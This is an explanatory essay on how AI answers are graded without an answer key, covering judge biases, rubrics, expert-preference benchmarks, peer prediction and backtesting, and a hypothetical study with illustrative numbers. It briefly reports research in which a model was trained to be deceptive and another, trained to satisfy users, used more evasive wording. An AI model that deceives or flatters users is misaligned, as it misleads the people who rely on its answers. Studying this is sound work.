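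Model judges have a similar bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Dongryeol Lee and colleagues added phrases expressing confidence or doubt to answers. All the judges they tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark such answers down, especially when the phrases expressed doubt. A judge can therefore rate "I think it was 1648, but I'm not certain" below "1648", even though both give the right year.

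Liang and colleagues found that a model trained to satisfy users used more weasel words, which seems to contradict these results. The two kinds of hedging may work differently. Hosking's models were told to write as if unfamiliar with the topic, which makes the writer look ignorant. Weasel words, as in "Studies suggest our product may help", avoid a commitment but still sound knowledgeable. These experiments didn't compare the two directly, so this explanation is a guess.

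### Vague questions or answers that are hard to check?

None of these experiments shows that graders miss more errors because a question is vague. To plant an error, researchers need a statement that is definitely false, so the tests always involve something checkable and leave out purely subjective judgments.

The experiments show that graders miss errors when checking takes more time, knowledge or evidence than they have. Wen's evaluators accepted many wrong answers even though the questions were precise, with one right answer or a fixed set of tests. The mathematics judges missed wrong numbers in solutions to problems with a single correct answer. Judges who had the relevant documents caught most of the outdated citations.

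The closest evidence for an effect of vagueness itself comes from RubricEval, a test of how accurately model judges apply a rubric. Farrow and colleagues report that even leading judges did poorly on it, and worst where there was no well-defined correct answer. That fits the popular suspicion that wrong answers pass more easily when questions are vague, but judges can misapply a rubric in many ways besides overlooking a false statement.

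In the medical tests, wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians who reviewed them agreed that they were serious. These precise errors passed because they appeared in long, open-ended answers, and the rubric writers could not predict every number a model might get wrong. A direct question that asked only for the correct dose would expose such an error, because a grader could compare one number with the answer key.

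## Scoring answers without an answer key

Most requests for advice, unlike questions about a drug's dose, have no answer key. To score advice, essays or research plans, researchers have to compare the answer with something else, such as a list of points to look for, experts' preferences, the model's other answers, other people's answers or later events. Each method misses some bad answers, so the choice of method affects how good AI appears to be at open-ended questions.

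### Rubrics with points and penalties

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric test in medicine. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, with rubrics by 262 physicians. Each rubric item has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the reply met it, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The score is:

score = (total points of the items met) / (sum of all positive points)

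Suppose a man writes that his chest has hurt since he shovelled snow. A rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining that the pain could come from his heart and 3 for asking about other symptoms. It might take off 8 for suggesting he wait until morning. A reply that recommends an ambulance and asks about symptoms, but says he could also wait until morning, scores (10 + 3 − 8) / 18, or 0.28. Without the penalty, it would score 0.72.

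The rubric catches the bad advice because a physician anticipated it. If the reply gave the wrong dose of aspirin instead, the score would change only if a rubric item mentioned the dose. The medical rubrics missed many planted errors for this reason.

### Completeness when many answers would do

A simple checklist also fails when good answers can use different examples. If someone asks which dishes contain a certain ingredient, two good answers might name entirely different dishes. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. The paper introduces Meta's GAMUT benchmark, which has 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what dish is in the picture and how to prepare it.

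For each question, a model and human annotators describe what a complete answer would contain. They distinguish between facts that an answer must include, lists where a few examples are enough, and processes whose steps must be in order. Fixed rules then turn this description into simple checks for a model judge. For example, a list of seven suitable dishes becomes one essential check for naming at least two of them and seven less important checks, one for each dish. Naming a dish outside the list doesn't affect the score.

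The judge decides whether the answer meets each check (M), partly meets it (P), leaves it out (S) or contradicts it (C). The score for a group of checks is:

score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer that meets three of five checks, partly meets one and omits one scores 3.5 / 5, or 0.70. If it contradicts the last check instead of omitting it, it scores 1.5 / 6, or 0.25. The final score weights essential content at 0.6, valuable content at 0.3 and background at 0.1.

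The deduction for contradictions discourages guessing, as does the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. If we ignore the small change in the denominator, guessing is better than saying nothing only when the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The right genus without the species counts as a partial answer and earns half a point, so naming the species is worth the risk only if it has more than about an 83 percent chance of being right.

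The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7 percent. An answer with all the essential content and nothing else would score 60 percent, so even the best model usually omitted or got wrong a good deal of what the rubrics listed. Chen and colleagues had also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft the questions and rubrics, which might have helped it even though people checked the drafts. GAMUT has the same weakness as other rubrics in that a false statement loses no points unless it contradicts a check. Under the rule about dishes outside the list, an answer could even include an invented dish without losing points.

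### Separate criteria and a single total

A combined score can hide changes in the individual scores. Zhou and Shbita had models turn written descriptions into sequence diagrams, which show the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. Many diagrams can fit one description, so they scored each diagram separately for qualities such as syntax, logic and completeness. Adjusting the prompt raised the logic score of Llama 3.1-8B from 67.7 to 80.6 and that of Granite 3.3-8B from 58.9 to 73.9, yet both models' combined scores fell. The combined score weights all criteria equally, so Llama's other scores must together have fallen by more than the 12.9 points it gained on logic. Someone who saw only the combined score would have discarded the new prompt without learning that it improved the logic of the diagrams but made them worse in other ways.

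A total score can also rise because an answer is more detailed, even if the underlying idea is the same. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote research ideas as short cards, then expanded some of them into longer plans without changing the core idea. Two model judges scored both versions from 1 to 5. For one group of ideas, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08, while importance fell from 4.18 to 3.95 with one judge and from 3.26 to 3.09 with the other. The researchers conclude that soundness scores mostly reflect how detailed the description is. The longer plans may also have contained better arguments, because the agents could look up more evidence while writing them, but they addressed the same problems, so their importance had not changed.

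### Using experts' preferences as the key

For some tasks nobody can write a useful rubric, because experts recognize good work more easily than they can define it. Researchers can then ask experts which of two answers is better and test whether a model agrees. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, did this for proposals in AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. They built the test in four steps:

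1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, most of which the model had derived from proposals by human researchers.
2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals, and each said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong.
3. The four split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
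4. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

This left 92 pairs. To check how reliable the preferences were, Baig and colleagues compared them with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

| Preferences included | Comparisons | Agreement |
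|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| The same, with a gap of two points or more | 19 | 83% |
| Final set, including proposals for different questions | 85 | 77% |

Random choices would agree 50 percent of the time, so the researchers' first opinions agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement. Agreement rose clearly only among preferences that researchers still felt sure of after discussion, and with so few comparisons, much of the increase from 59 to 68 percent could be chance.

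The 77 percent is also an estimate, because often no outside researcher had read both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83 percent where one person had scored both, but they could calculate this for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 percent of the time, but only with the most reasoning; with the least, it reached 48 percent. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, so the differences between models mean little. Still, it is striking that models which lead on mathematics and software did no better than guessing here.

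The models failed partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the original question when both proposals responded to the same one. The instructions had told both people and models not to do this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on those 18 pairs. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent accuracy, not far from the human estimate.

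The comparison also favours the humans, because only the researchers discussed the proposals before giving their final scores. But each researcher had only about six minutes to read a proposal and four to discuss it, so a slower and more careful expert might have done better than 77 percent.

### What filtering for agreement leaves out

The filters made the preferences more reliable by discarding most of the difficult cases. After discussion, there were 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question. Only 65 involved strong confidence, and 19 of those also had a gap of at least two points. The benchmark therefore tests models mainly on pairs where one proposal seemed clearly better to someone.

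In recordings of the discussions, about 17 percent of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal and 9 percent because someone didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can fix both. But 23 percent came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would work on new cases, and 21 percent from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease. These last two kinds are a large part of what makes judging research subjective, and the filters make them less common. TASTE would give a model no credit for predicting better than the experts which of two contested proposals would succeed.

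In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They collected 35,209 submissions, kept papers whose reviewers gave similar soundness scores, and dropped those with middling scores. After further checks, 1,099 remained. They removed the results from each paper and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis.

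Even on these clearer cases, the models on average approved 74.0 percent of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound. A stricter prompt cut this to 19.9 percent, but it also cut approval of sound proposals from 91.8 percent to 36.2 percent. The models rejected more proposals of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. The average of their accuracy on sound and on unsound proposals was 59 percent with the ordinary prompt and 58 percent with the stricter one.

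The reviewers had an unfair advantage because they had read the full papers, including the results. So Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often treat the rate at which experts agree with each other as the best result a model could get. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

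agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 77 percent then means that p is about 0.87. A perfect judge would match one expert's choices 87 percent of the time, well above the 77 percent rate at which experts match each other. Before any filtering, agreement was 53 percent, so p would be only 0.62, and even a perfect judge would have matched an expert 62 percent of the time. Low agreement therefore makes it hard to tell an excellent judge from a mediocre one, but a model can still score higher than the experts do.

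If experts share a prejudice, they will agree often and still be wrong, so p will be lower than the formula gives. If they disagree because they value different things, there may be no better proposal for a perfect judge to find.

Two studies from 2026 compared model judges with experts and seem to reach opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues had three experts score 72 research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', which Liu and colleagues take as support for using the model as a judge. But GPT-6 Astra had also helped generate the ideas, and a correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too generous, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

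*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) had a professional annotation team, a human non-expert, and five models label the same 90 astronomy research questions. Using summaries of later papers, they judged whether scientists had since answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without settling it, or ignored it. The professional team and the non-expert agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. The models' agreement with the professional team ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two most advanced models, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other.

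In both studies, a model agreed with the experts about as well as people agreed with each other. That is reassuring when people agree reasonably well, as in the study of research ideas. It means very little at a kappa of 0.17, and Mao concludes that the labels were too unclear for anyone to apply reliably. Checking one model against another is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were. The models may agree with each other because they learned from similar text or because they resolve unclear instructions in the same way.

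### Looking for contradictions

Researchers can catch some mistakes without an expert, because contradictory answers can't all be right. Besides rewording a question, they can ask several questions whose answers must be consistent. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records sometimes both improved and worsened over time. A record can only improve, so at least one of those forecasts must be wrong, whatever the future record turns out to be.

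A similar test is to reverse the order of two options, which should not affect a judge's choice. In *TASTE*, reversing the order changed the probability that models gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points.

Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. When Mao reran one model judge with the same instructions, it gave the same label to 93 to 97 percent of the questions, but its kappa with the professional annotators was only 0.26.

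Another check is to give the judge cases where the correct verdict is known. Mao paired each of the 90 research questions with papers retrieved for a different question, so the correct verdict was always that the papers did not address it. The judge still said they did in 18 cases, compared with 67 when it was given the right papers. It made this error on 5 of 16 generic questions about whether a famous result holds, but on only 1 of 16 specific questions about conflicting findings. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the suspicion that graders have more trouble recognizing irrelevant material when the question is vague.

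### Asking people to predict other people's answers

Peer prediction scores an answer by how it relates to the answers that others give. The best-known method is the Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec published in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives their own answer and also estimates what share of the group will choose each option. Their score has two parts:

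score = log(x / y) + Σ xₖ log(pₖ / xₖ)

In the first part, x is the share of people who gave the same answer as this person, and y is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of n predictions). An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The second part compares the person's prediction pₖ with the actual share xₖ for every option k. It is zero if the predictions are perfect and negative otherwise.

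Suppose ten historians are asked whether the Peace of Westphalia was a good settlement. Six say yes and each predict that 80 percent of the group will say yes. Four say no and each predict that 60 percent will say yes. The geometric means of the predicted shares are 0.71 for yes and 0.26 for no.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
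| Yes | 0.60 | 0.71 | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

The minority gets the higher score because its view is more common than the group expected. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. The historians who say no predict a larger share of no answers than the other historians do. Someone who holds a view should therefore expect it to be more popular than the group predicts. Prelec proved that answering honestly is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people's expectations about the group differ only because their own opinions differ.

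The score encourages people to say what they really think about a question whose answer nobody can check, but it doesn't establish that the settlement was bad. It also depends on people forming their views separately, so ten copies of one language model would not count as ten historians. If several models have learned the same mistake from the same texts, each will be good at predicting that the others make it.

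Researchers have begun to use related methods on language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen rewarded a model's answer for how well it helped predict other models' answers. They first trained a model to be deceptive, then found that training it with this reward restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when they used a far smaller model to calculate the reward. This suggests that a weak grader can sometimes supervise a stronger model without an answer key. But truthfulness is easiest to test on questions that have correct answers, so the result is weaker evidence about questions of advice or taste.

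### Waiting for an answer key

Some questions can be scored once the outcome is known. If a model gives a party an 80 percent chance of winning next year's election, a researcher can calculate the forecast's Brier score after the election. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. The forecast scores 0.04 if the party wins and 0.64 if it loses. A forecaster who never commits and always says 50 percent scores 0.25, which is poor but much better than the 0.64 for a confident forecast that turns out wrong. On average, forecasters do best by giving the probability they actually believe.

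Waiting for outcomes takes years, so researchers also run backtests, in which they give a system only information available before a certain date and score it on what happened afterwards. The labels that annotators could not agree on in Mao's study came from a backtest. Mao used different methods to generate research questions from astronomy papers published by the end of 2020, then looked for answers in papers from 2021 to 2026.

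One question was whether the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b really has as little water as an influential analysis had found, or whether that result came from the method of analysis. Three later studies found a normal amount of water. Mao counts this as a success because those studies carried out the test described in the question and overturned a published claim.

The main comparison used 125 questions from each method, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The figures are percentages of the questions.

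| How the questions arose | Taken up by later papers | Answered | Claim overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 read earlier papers and proposed questions | 96 | 15 | 0 |
| A template asked about randomly chosen claims | 73 | 11 | 0 |
| A program found conflicting results and filled in a template | 77 | 25 | 2 |
| The same program found the conflicts and GPT-4.1 phrased the questions | 74 | 39 | 13 |

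GPT-4.1's own questions score very well in the first column but little better than random in the second. Only 5 percent of them named a particular planet or other object. Later papers will almost certainly give attention to a question about how to understand planetary atmospheres better, but none will settle it. Vague questions therefore do well on a test that counts attention but not on one that counts answers. The same model was much more useful when it had a specific conflict to put into words.

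A model may also have read the later papers in training. Mao repeated the test with a cutoff in 2024, after most of GPT-4.1's training data, and the share of the model's own questions that later papers answered rose only slightly, from 14.7 to 16.0 percent, so memory doesn't seem to explain much of that result. Mao has also set aside 200 questions from August 2026 to score against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no current model can have read.

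But someone still has to decide whether the later papers answer the question, so they are not a complete answer key. Annotators agreed very little, which makes the percentages unreliable. The comparisons between methods are more reliable, because two other model judges never reversed the ranking, though they sometimes gave both methods zero. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether AI systems could rediscover ideas from 69 later papers. The best system found the central mechanism of 21 percent of the papers when GPT-6 Astra scored it, but 11 percent when Claude Opus 5.5 did.

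Counting citations avoids that judgment. *TastyBench* ranks 38 papers from early 2024 by citations per month, then tests whether a model given only each paper's main idea produces a similar ranking. The count is objective, but it measures attention, which depends on fashion and the authors' fame as well as quality. Good ideas can also go unnoticed for years. One of Mao's questions had to wait until the James Webb Space Telescope was operating.

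For personal advice, outcomes help less. Someone who changes careers and is happy five years later doesn't know whether staying would have been better.

### Comparing an answer with the spread of opinion

If a question is wholly subjective, disagreement between people is not an error to filter out. Researchers can instead test whether a model knows how people's opinions divide. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, did this for judgments about whether a text is sarcastic, positive or offensive. Between three and six people had labelled each text. The model gives a label and its confidence, and the researchers compare these with the shares of people who chose each label:

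error = ½ × (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂|)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities the model gives to the two labels, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares of people who chose them. Suppose three of five people find a joke offensive. A model that calls it offensive with 95 percent confidence has an error of 0.35. A model that calls it inoffensive with 55 percent confidence has an error of 0.15, even though it chose the minority label. Under an answer key based on the majority, the first model would be right and the second wrong.

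Lu and colleagues made this measure part of the training reward and report that the models' confidence then matched human disagreement more closely, without making their labels less accurate. The measure can detect overconfidence on questions that divide people, which neither a majority vote nor a benchmark filtered for agreement can do.

Its main weakness is the small number of opinions. With five annotators, one changed answer moves the human share by 20 percentage points, so part of the apparent spread is due to chance. The annotators may also differ from the people whose reactions matter, for example if the joke is about a group that none of them belongs to. The method is also misleading for questions of fact. If 60 percent of people believe a myth, a model that gives it a 60 percent probability gets a perfect score.

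Even for matters of taste, knowing how opinion divides is only part of a good answer. It helps someone who wants to know whether a joke will offend colleagues, but is less useful to someone choosing between two jobs. That person needs advice that fits their own priorities, and the views of five strangers may be irrelevant. To score such advice, graders need information about the asker, as in the experiments that gave them details of the person's situation.

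## A test that could settle the question

Wording experiments keep the subject the same but leave out human experts. Examinations include human candidates, but their essays usually cover different material from their closed questions. A study could avoid both problems by asking AI systems and experts precise and vague questions about the same subjects. The following design is hypothetical, and all its numbers, including the results, are illustrative.

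### Families of questions

The researchers running this test would first have to define "vague question." In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks to see whether they test the abilities their creators claim. About 78 percent of the benchmarks defined the ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a broad concept separately. The researchers running this test would therefore score each kind of vague question separately and never average the scores into one.

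They choose ten fields, pick 20 subjects in each, and write five kinds of question about every subject. For the Peace of Westphalia, the family might be:

| Kind | Question |
|---|---|
| Precise | In what month and year did the emperor and France sign their treaty at Münster? |
| Coarse answer allowed | Roughly when did the emperor and France sign their treaty at Münster? |
| Detail missing | In what month and year did they sign the peace at Münster? |
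| Open-ended | How did the Thirty Years' War come to an end? |
| Subjective | Was the Peace of Westphalia a good settlement? |

A good answer to the open-ended question will probably mention the treaty and its date. The researchers can then compare how often a model gets the same fact wrong when someone asks for it directly and when it comes up in an essay.

This study also uses three wordings of each question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, and collected six answers to each question. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each was only 85.8 percent. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family, they were usually on just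 one of the four questions. A study with a single wording could therefore mistake a quirk of that wording for an effect of precision.

The researchers should draw the subjects of their questions at random from a long list, such as the articles in an encyclopedia. Kelly and colleagues instead kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but in this test it would make AI look worse on whichever kind of question the researchers filtered most strictly. More than a quarter of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on material that was easy to get.

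### Answers from models and experts

Five kinds of question in three wordings make 15 questions per subject. With 15 experts in each field, every expert can answer one question about each of the 20 subjects. No expert gets a second question on the same subject, because a question that names the emperor and France would reveal the detail missing from another.

The models answer all 3,000 questions four times, each time in a new chat. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which taking four answers instead of one halves the variance of a model's score. Further repeats help less and less, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

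Experts and models write in plain text, with the same word limit and the same access to search. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, calls for evaluators to state how many people took part in a human comparison, how they were recruited, their qualifications and what resources they could use.

### Blind grading and planted errors

One group of specialists rates each answer as a whole from 0 to 10 without knowing who wrote it, and a second group checks the facts. The groups are separate because graders who find one fault in an answer tend to find others. Every grader marks both AI and human answers to every kind of question, so a strict grader lowers all the averages by about the same amount.

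Each answer needs several graders. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in computing education in which 28 graders who shared a rubric hardly agreed with one another, and were inconsistent even when they marked the same work again.

Adding questions can't make up for having too few judges. Suppose one model judge scores AI-written essays half a point higher than other judges do. That half point stays in the result whether the judge marks 100 essays or 10,000. Anand (2026) measured this effect with 350,000 judgments in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. On MT-Bench, a single current judge could not reach a conventional level of reliability with any number of questions, while a panel of five could. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, largely solved the problem, but a model then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.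 Researchers running the test would therefore have to show judges each pair in both orders.

The fact-checkers split each open answer into separate claims. *TriQua* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps only the objective parts of a text and attaches details such as cause and sequence to the claims they qualify. For example, "This left them with nothing to lose" would become "The confiscations left many exiles with nothing to lose." *DecMetrics* (2025) adds a check that each claim can be verified, since a writer's hypothetical examples might otherwise count as errors.

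To find out how many mistakes the checkers miss, the researchers take answers that specialists have thoroughly verified, change one fact in some of them, and mix them all in with the other answers. The researchers then measure the checkers' sensitivity on the altered answers and specificity on the unaltered ones.

The researchers need separate figures for each kind of question, and for AI and human answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how using the same figures for different groups can mislead. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but the judge was much worse at telling the better model's right answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models, the better one appeared to be 33 points behind.

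### Correcting for missed errors

The share of answers that checkers flag includes some sound answers and leaves out some wrong ones:

flagged rate = (true error rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true error rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges:

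true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the checkers get these results for the AI answers:

| | Open-ended questions | Precise questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 10% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calculation | 0.07 / 0.47 | 0.11 / 0.97 |
| True error rate | about 15% | about 11% |

Before the correction, the AI seems slightly more accurate on open-ended questions than on precise ones. The correction reverses this order because the checkers missed half of the wrong open-ended answers. Out of 1,000 open-ended answers, about 149 are wrong. The checkers catch about 74 of those and wrongly flag about 26 of the 851 correct answers, for a total of 100 flags.

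All three inputs must refer to the same unit. If an open answer contains 15 claims and checkers pass 99.8 percent of true claims, they pass only about 97 percent of fully correct answers (0.998 to the power of 15). Using 0.998 in the formula instead of 0.97 would give an error rate of 20 percent instead of 15. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns about this mismatch and adds that if a grader with low sensitivity flags almost nothing, the true error rate could still be high.

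Lee and colleagues show that the planted set can contain a much larger share of errors than ordinary answers do without biasing the result. But the correction assumes that checkers find planted errors as easily as natural ones. Planting mistakes that models have made would help. An answer with several natural errors is also easier to catch than one with a single planted error, so the corrected rate for open answers may be somewhat too high.

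The correction also adds uncertainty. With f for the flagged rate, e for the corrected error rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + e²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − e)²c(1 − c)/m₂] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of ordinary answers, m₁ the number with planted errors and m₂ the number of verified sound ones. With 1,000 independent answers of each kind, 100 planted errors and 200 sound answers, the gap between the two error rates is 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the reversal could easily be chance. With 5,000 answers, 800 planted errors and 1,600 sound answers, the margin falls to about 2.8 points, just small enough to support the reversal.

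### The main comparison

The main result is a difference of differences:

D = (AI − human on vague questions) − (AI − human on precise questions)

Suppose the study finds these averages, with error rates already corrected:

| | Precise questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI rating, out of 10 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Expert rating, out of 10 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| AI answers with an error | 11% | 15% |
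| Expert answers with an error | 18% | 10% |

For ratings, D is (8.4 − 8.1) − (8.0 − 6.5) = −1.2. For errors, it is (15 − 10) − (11 − 18) = +12 percentage points. By both measures, the AI does worse relative to experts on open-ended questions than on precise ones.

Each meaning of "better" has its own test:

| Meaning of "better" | Comparison (open-ended minus precise) | Supports the popular impression if | Illustrative result |
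|---|---|---|---|
| Rated higher | AI rating | above zero | +0.4 |
| Wrong less often | AI error rate | below zero | +4 points |
| Stronger compared with experts | D for ratings | above zero | −1.2 |
| Stronger compared with experts | D for errors | below zero | +12 points |

On these figures, the popular impression would be correct only about ratings. Even the higher ratings would be little evidence of anything specific to AI, because the experts' ratings rose by 1.6 points from precise to open-ended questions and the AI's by only 0.4. If D were close to zero while both groups got higher ratings on open-ended questions, people would have noticed an effect of the questions and attributed it to AI. If D were positive for both ratings and errors, moving from precise to open-ended questions would raise both the AI's ratings and its errors relative to the experts', which would suggest masked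 errors.

D doesn't show who is better overall. In the example, the AI gets higher ratings than the experts on both kinds of question, even though D is negative.

The result for ratings is also less secure than the one for errors, because it depends on the scale. Going from 8.1 to 8.4 may be a bigger improvement than going from 6.5 to 8.0 if graders rarely give high marks. Stretching the top of the scale could then shrink D to zero or make it positive. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, explains that rescaling can remove such a difference only if neither group overtakes the other. Rescaling can't remove the difference for errors, because the AI is ahead of the experts on precise questions and behind them on open-ended ones.

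### How many subjects the study needs

Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the proposed study, the main mistake to avoid is treating the 3,000 questions as independent, since each subject has 15 of them. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The simplest solution is to calculate D once for each subject, which gives 200 observations.

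In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models takes about 969 questions. D subtracts one gap from another, which doubles the variance if the two gaps are unrelated. The same precision would then take about 1,940 subjects. With 200 subjects, the study could reliably detect a D of about 9 points out of 100, or 0.9 on the ten-point rating scale. That is enough to detect the −1.2 in the example but not a subtle effect.

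These calculations leave out disagreement between graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in two applications, standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small when they ignored factors such as the choice of model judge and the wording of its instructions.

### Which questions are equally hard?

One objection is that the comparison is unfair unless the precise and vague questions are equally difficult, and difficulty can differ between people and models. Kelly and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.64) between human and model accuracy across 19 types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. The study may have exaggerated this contrast by selecting questions that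 models failed. But *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a similar mismatch on GPQA-Diamond, where a question's difficulty for 22 models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned.

Vague and precise questions don't have to be equally difficult for D to work, as long as any extra difficulty affects AI and experts alike. D can mislead when the difficulty affects only one of them. For example, if a model has memorized an exact date that a historian would normally look up, the AI's lead on precise questions is large and D is negative, even if the AI's essays are excellent. Giving both sides a search engine reduces this problem.

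The researchers could also look separately at subjects on which AI and experts did equally well on the precise questions. For those subjects, D is the gap on the vague questions. They should use one wording to choose the subjects and the other two to measure the result. Otherwise they would pick some subjects where the scores were equal only by luck.

### What splitting an essay leaves out

An essay can be wrong even if every claim in it is true. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that splitting a text into claims can remove context, and that a claim may look well supported until the reader learns of a condition the writer left out. An essay on the end of the Thirty Years' War could get every date right and still give a trivial reason as the main cause of the peace.

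The specialists' overall ratings should reflect this. To test whether they do, the researchers could alter some essays by swapping the main cause with a minor one, or deleting a crucial condition, without making any statement false. If the ratings didn't fall, they would be poor evidence of the quality of an essay's judgment.

Some failures will still be too unusual for any planned test to find. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that someone can specify precisely and grade automatically. They recommend that experts also closely study a few long, realistic tasks, but accept that such studies are hard to reproduce and can't cleanly rank models. In the test proposed here, specialists could closely read all the answers on 20 subjects to help explain D. The test would still cover only short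 answers, so even a clearly positive D would not refute the claim that AI lags behind experts on research projects lasting days.

### Questions without an error rate

For purely subjective questions, the study can compare ratings but not error rates, because a judgment about the Peace of Westphalia, for example, can't be an error.

The ratings should come from people who face the question themselves. For career advice, researchers could recruit people who are thinking of changing jobs, have them describe their situation to both the model and an expert, and ask them to rate both replies without knowing which is which. The researchers could ask for new ratings six months later, when the appeal of a flattering reply may have worn off.

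An average rating of answers to subjective questions can hide important disagreement between raters. If every rater gives one answer a 6, while half give another a 10 and the other half give it a 2, both answers average 6, but half the raters much prefer the second. Bean and colleagues recommend measures that preserve this variation and checks for differences between groups of raters. D for subjective questions might then be positive for one group and negative for another, and both results could be correct.
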